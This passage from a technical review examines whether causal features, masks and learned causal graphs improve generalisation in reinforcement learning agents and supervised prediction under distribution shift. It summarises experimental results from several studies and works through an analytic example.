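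Most models scored well on predicting the blocks, yet agents that planned with them often did only slightly better than random, especially when there were more blocks. Ke and colleagues found some correlation between the prediction scores and the agents' success, but it did not hold consistently across models and environments. Measuring only how accurately a causal model predicts may therefore overstate its value to an agent.

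How well a representation generalises on a simple proxy task can predict more reliably how well an agent will generalise. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 image representations with variational autoencoders and more than 10,000 policies that used them to control a simulated robot. The proxy task was a reliable predictor across many kinds of shift, so researchers can use it to compare representations without the computation needed to train agents. Many of the agents also coped surprisingly well with realistic shifts, including the move from simulation to a real robot. An experiment on causal representations therefore needs a strong ordinary representation as its baseline.

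### When the experimenters supply the mask

The December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues adds 11 test environments, each designed around one causal problem, such as a spurious feature or a hidden common cause, and tests several causal algorithms in them. In a pole-balancing task, it compares one of these algorithms, CausalPPO, with ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO receives spurious features that correlate with the best action during training, while the experimenters removed these features by hand from CausalPPO's input. The table gives average returns out of a maximum of 500.

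| Pole | PPO: training, test | CausalPPO: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 416, 15 | 500, 500 |
| twice as long | 460, 23 | 487, 487 |
| three times as heavy | 490, 14 | 346, 347 |

PPO's collapse shows how heavily an agent can rely on a shortcut, while CausalPPO's stable score follows from its design. The reported "gap reduction" of 99.8 to 100% therefore measures how much a correct mask helps, not how well the method can learn one. With the heavy pole, CausalPPO scored 144 lower than PPO in training.

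The same environment could test whether an agent can learn the mask. Each of its four training domains has a different spurious signal, so a method could look for features whose relation to the best action stays stable across domains. A further comparison could withhold one useful feature, such as the pole's speed, to measure how much a mistake in the mask reduces performance. The survey reports neither experiment. Caron and colleagues' agent faced the harder problem of learning from data what to ignore, in its case an unreliable light, though with far fewer variables.

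Two of the survey's other comparisons change more than the causal part. In four games, a hidden variable determines the best behaviour in each episode, and every step gives a noisy hint about it. PPO without memory succeeded in 75% of episodes on average, and CAE-PPO in 99%, the same as an agent that knew the hidden variable. But CAE-PPO collects the hints with a recurrent network trained on the true values of the hidden variable. A recurrent agent without those labels, such as RL², could also collect the hints, so it would be the proper baseline.

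The other comparison uses confounded recordings. A policy that received a measurement related to the hidden cause earned 0.71 on average, and one without the measurement earned 0.43. The first policy learned by ordinary imitation with one extra input. The experiment shows that the measurement is useful, but an agent with no causal model would benefit from it in the same way.

### Causal features in real prediction tasks

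The most extensive negative evidence comes from supervised prediction. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) collected 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has natural domains (different populations or settings), so a model can be trained on some and tested on another. They used published research to sort each task's features by their relation to the target.

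One task is to predict whether a person has diabetes, where the model is tested on people of a different race from those it was trained on. Only four of the 25 features, including sex and education, are clearly causes. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features adds others such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also be affected by it. Six features, such as high blood pressure, are more likely to be effects of diabetes.

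Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. Within the margin of error, models with all features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models with the broader causal set came second, and those with the strict set came last. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy when the domain changed. Five of the tasks included features that were probably effects of the target, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Special methods for finding stable predictors did no better than standard models with the broader causal set.

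The strict sets are often very small, which explains part of the result. In two intensive-care tasks, they contain five of 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, models that used them mostly predicted the more common answer for everyone, so they had little accuracy to lose. Some features may also have been sorted wrongly, but moving single features in or out hardly changed the findings. Random subsets of features did not beat the full set, with a few exceptions in one task about pupils' answers to exercises.

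*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result in medicine. Its model, which predicts from direct causes only, was accurate on patients from outside the training distribution, but a version fine-tuned on all the variables was more accurate.

### How large the shift has to be

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory that a predictor based on all the direct causes of the target has the lowest worst-case error when the other variables can change without limit. But real domains may differ much less, and the data may lack some of the causes. If domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best predictor for one domain is also the best for the others, and it can use every feature.

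Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which one can calculate the turning point. It is a simplified model of a disease Y with two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, a constant t is added to X₁, X₂ and the equation for X₃, while the equation for X₄ stays the same. The table gives the expected squared errors of predictors from the old population. The last row follows from the same equations.

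| Features used | Error in the new population | t = 0.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both causes and the stable symptom X₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2.25 | 11 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.22. For larger shifts, including the unstable symptom X₃ makes predictions worse. The best stable predictor still includes a symptom, so restricting a model to causes can discard useful evidence even when the shift is large.

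A few samples from the new population can help choose between such predictors. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the predictors' errors, and that no method can reliably use fewer. At t = 3, the full predictor's error is 0.83 higher than that of the best stable one. At t = 1.3, the difference is only 0.02, so the choice takes about 40 times as many samples, though a wrong choice would add little error. This suggests that an agent that records some transitions in a new task should keep both a causal and an unrestricted model and use those transitions to choose between them.

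Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious correlations harmful. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in new ones, so removing spurious features brings no benefit. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using data from before and after a natural intervention such as a pandemic.

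Average accuracy can also hide the harm from relying on spurious correlations. Suppose 80% of test images have the usual background and 20% an unusual one. A model that relies on the background gets 95% of the first group right and 30% of the second, which makes 82% overall. A model that ignores the background gets 80% in both groups, so its average is slightly lower. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups in which higher accuracy in training goes with lower accuracy in the test. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set. These findings make good average accuracy weaker evidence that correlations are harmless, but they do not show that causal features would have done better in Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

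### What carries over to reinforcement learning

An agent has to account for the effects of its actions, and classification accuracy does not measure this ability. For example, a classifier can detect a disease from a symptom, but treating only the symptom does not cure the disease. Distribution shifts can also be larger in reinforcement learning than in classification, because a new policy may lead to states that rarely occurred in training.

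Time order also reduces the accuracy that agents lose by using masks, because none of a world model's inputs can be an effect of its output. If the current state and action include every cause, the variables outside a correct mask add no information, so leaving them out does not reduce accuracy.

This changes when a cause is missing from the data. If a car's recordings do not include rain, the wiper helps predict how well the car will brake on a wet road. A mask that allows only real causes removes the wiper, which makes the predictions worse unless the task is one where the wiper no longer indicates rain, in which case they become more reliable. The same trade-off appears in Nastl and Hardt's data, where some causes of the target were probably missing too.

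### What a wrong graph costs

In the experiments of Scherrer and colleagues, the superfluous inputs of the undirected graph did harm only when an intervention affected them, while the reversed graph, which lacked the real causes, did worse in every setting. It may therefore be safer to keep an uncertain arrow in a causal graph than to delete it, unless there is reason to expect its input to become misleading.

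Suppose the data in the example with two causes and two symptoms come from two populations that differ only in X₁. Kostin and colleagues show that invariant causal prediction then finds X₁ but not X₂. Although X₁ is a real cause, a predictor that uses it alone has a larger error than one that uses all four features, whatever the size of the shift. A partly correct graph can therefore be worse than no graph, as Ghosh's corrupted masks also showed in world models.

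Such mistakes are likely with real data. Kostin and colleagues applied invariant causal prediction to gene-expression measurements with many unobserved variables, and it accepted no set of features. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, it identified causes in one of six cases, and two classic discovery algorithms did so in four of 14 and one of 14. One of these algorithms classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although unemployment more plausibly affects the number of weeks worked. Scherrer and colleagues' learned graph matched the true one, but only with enough data, and their variables had no hidden common causes.

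For meta-RL, the corresponding experiment would start with a simulator whose causal graph is known and an agent such as AdaRL. Researchers would add or delete one arrow at a time, retrain the agent on the same data, and measure its return on held-out, recombined and out-of-range tasks. The results would show how accurate a learned graph must be for an agent to perform better with it than with no graph.
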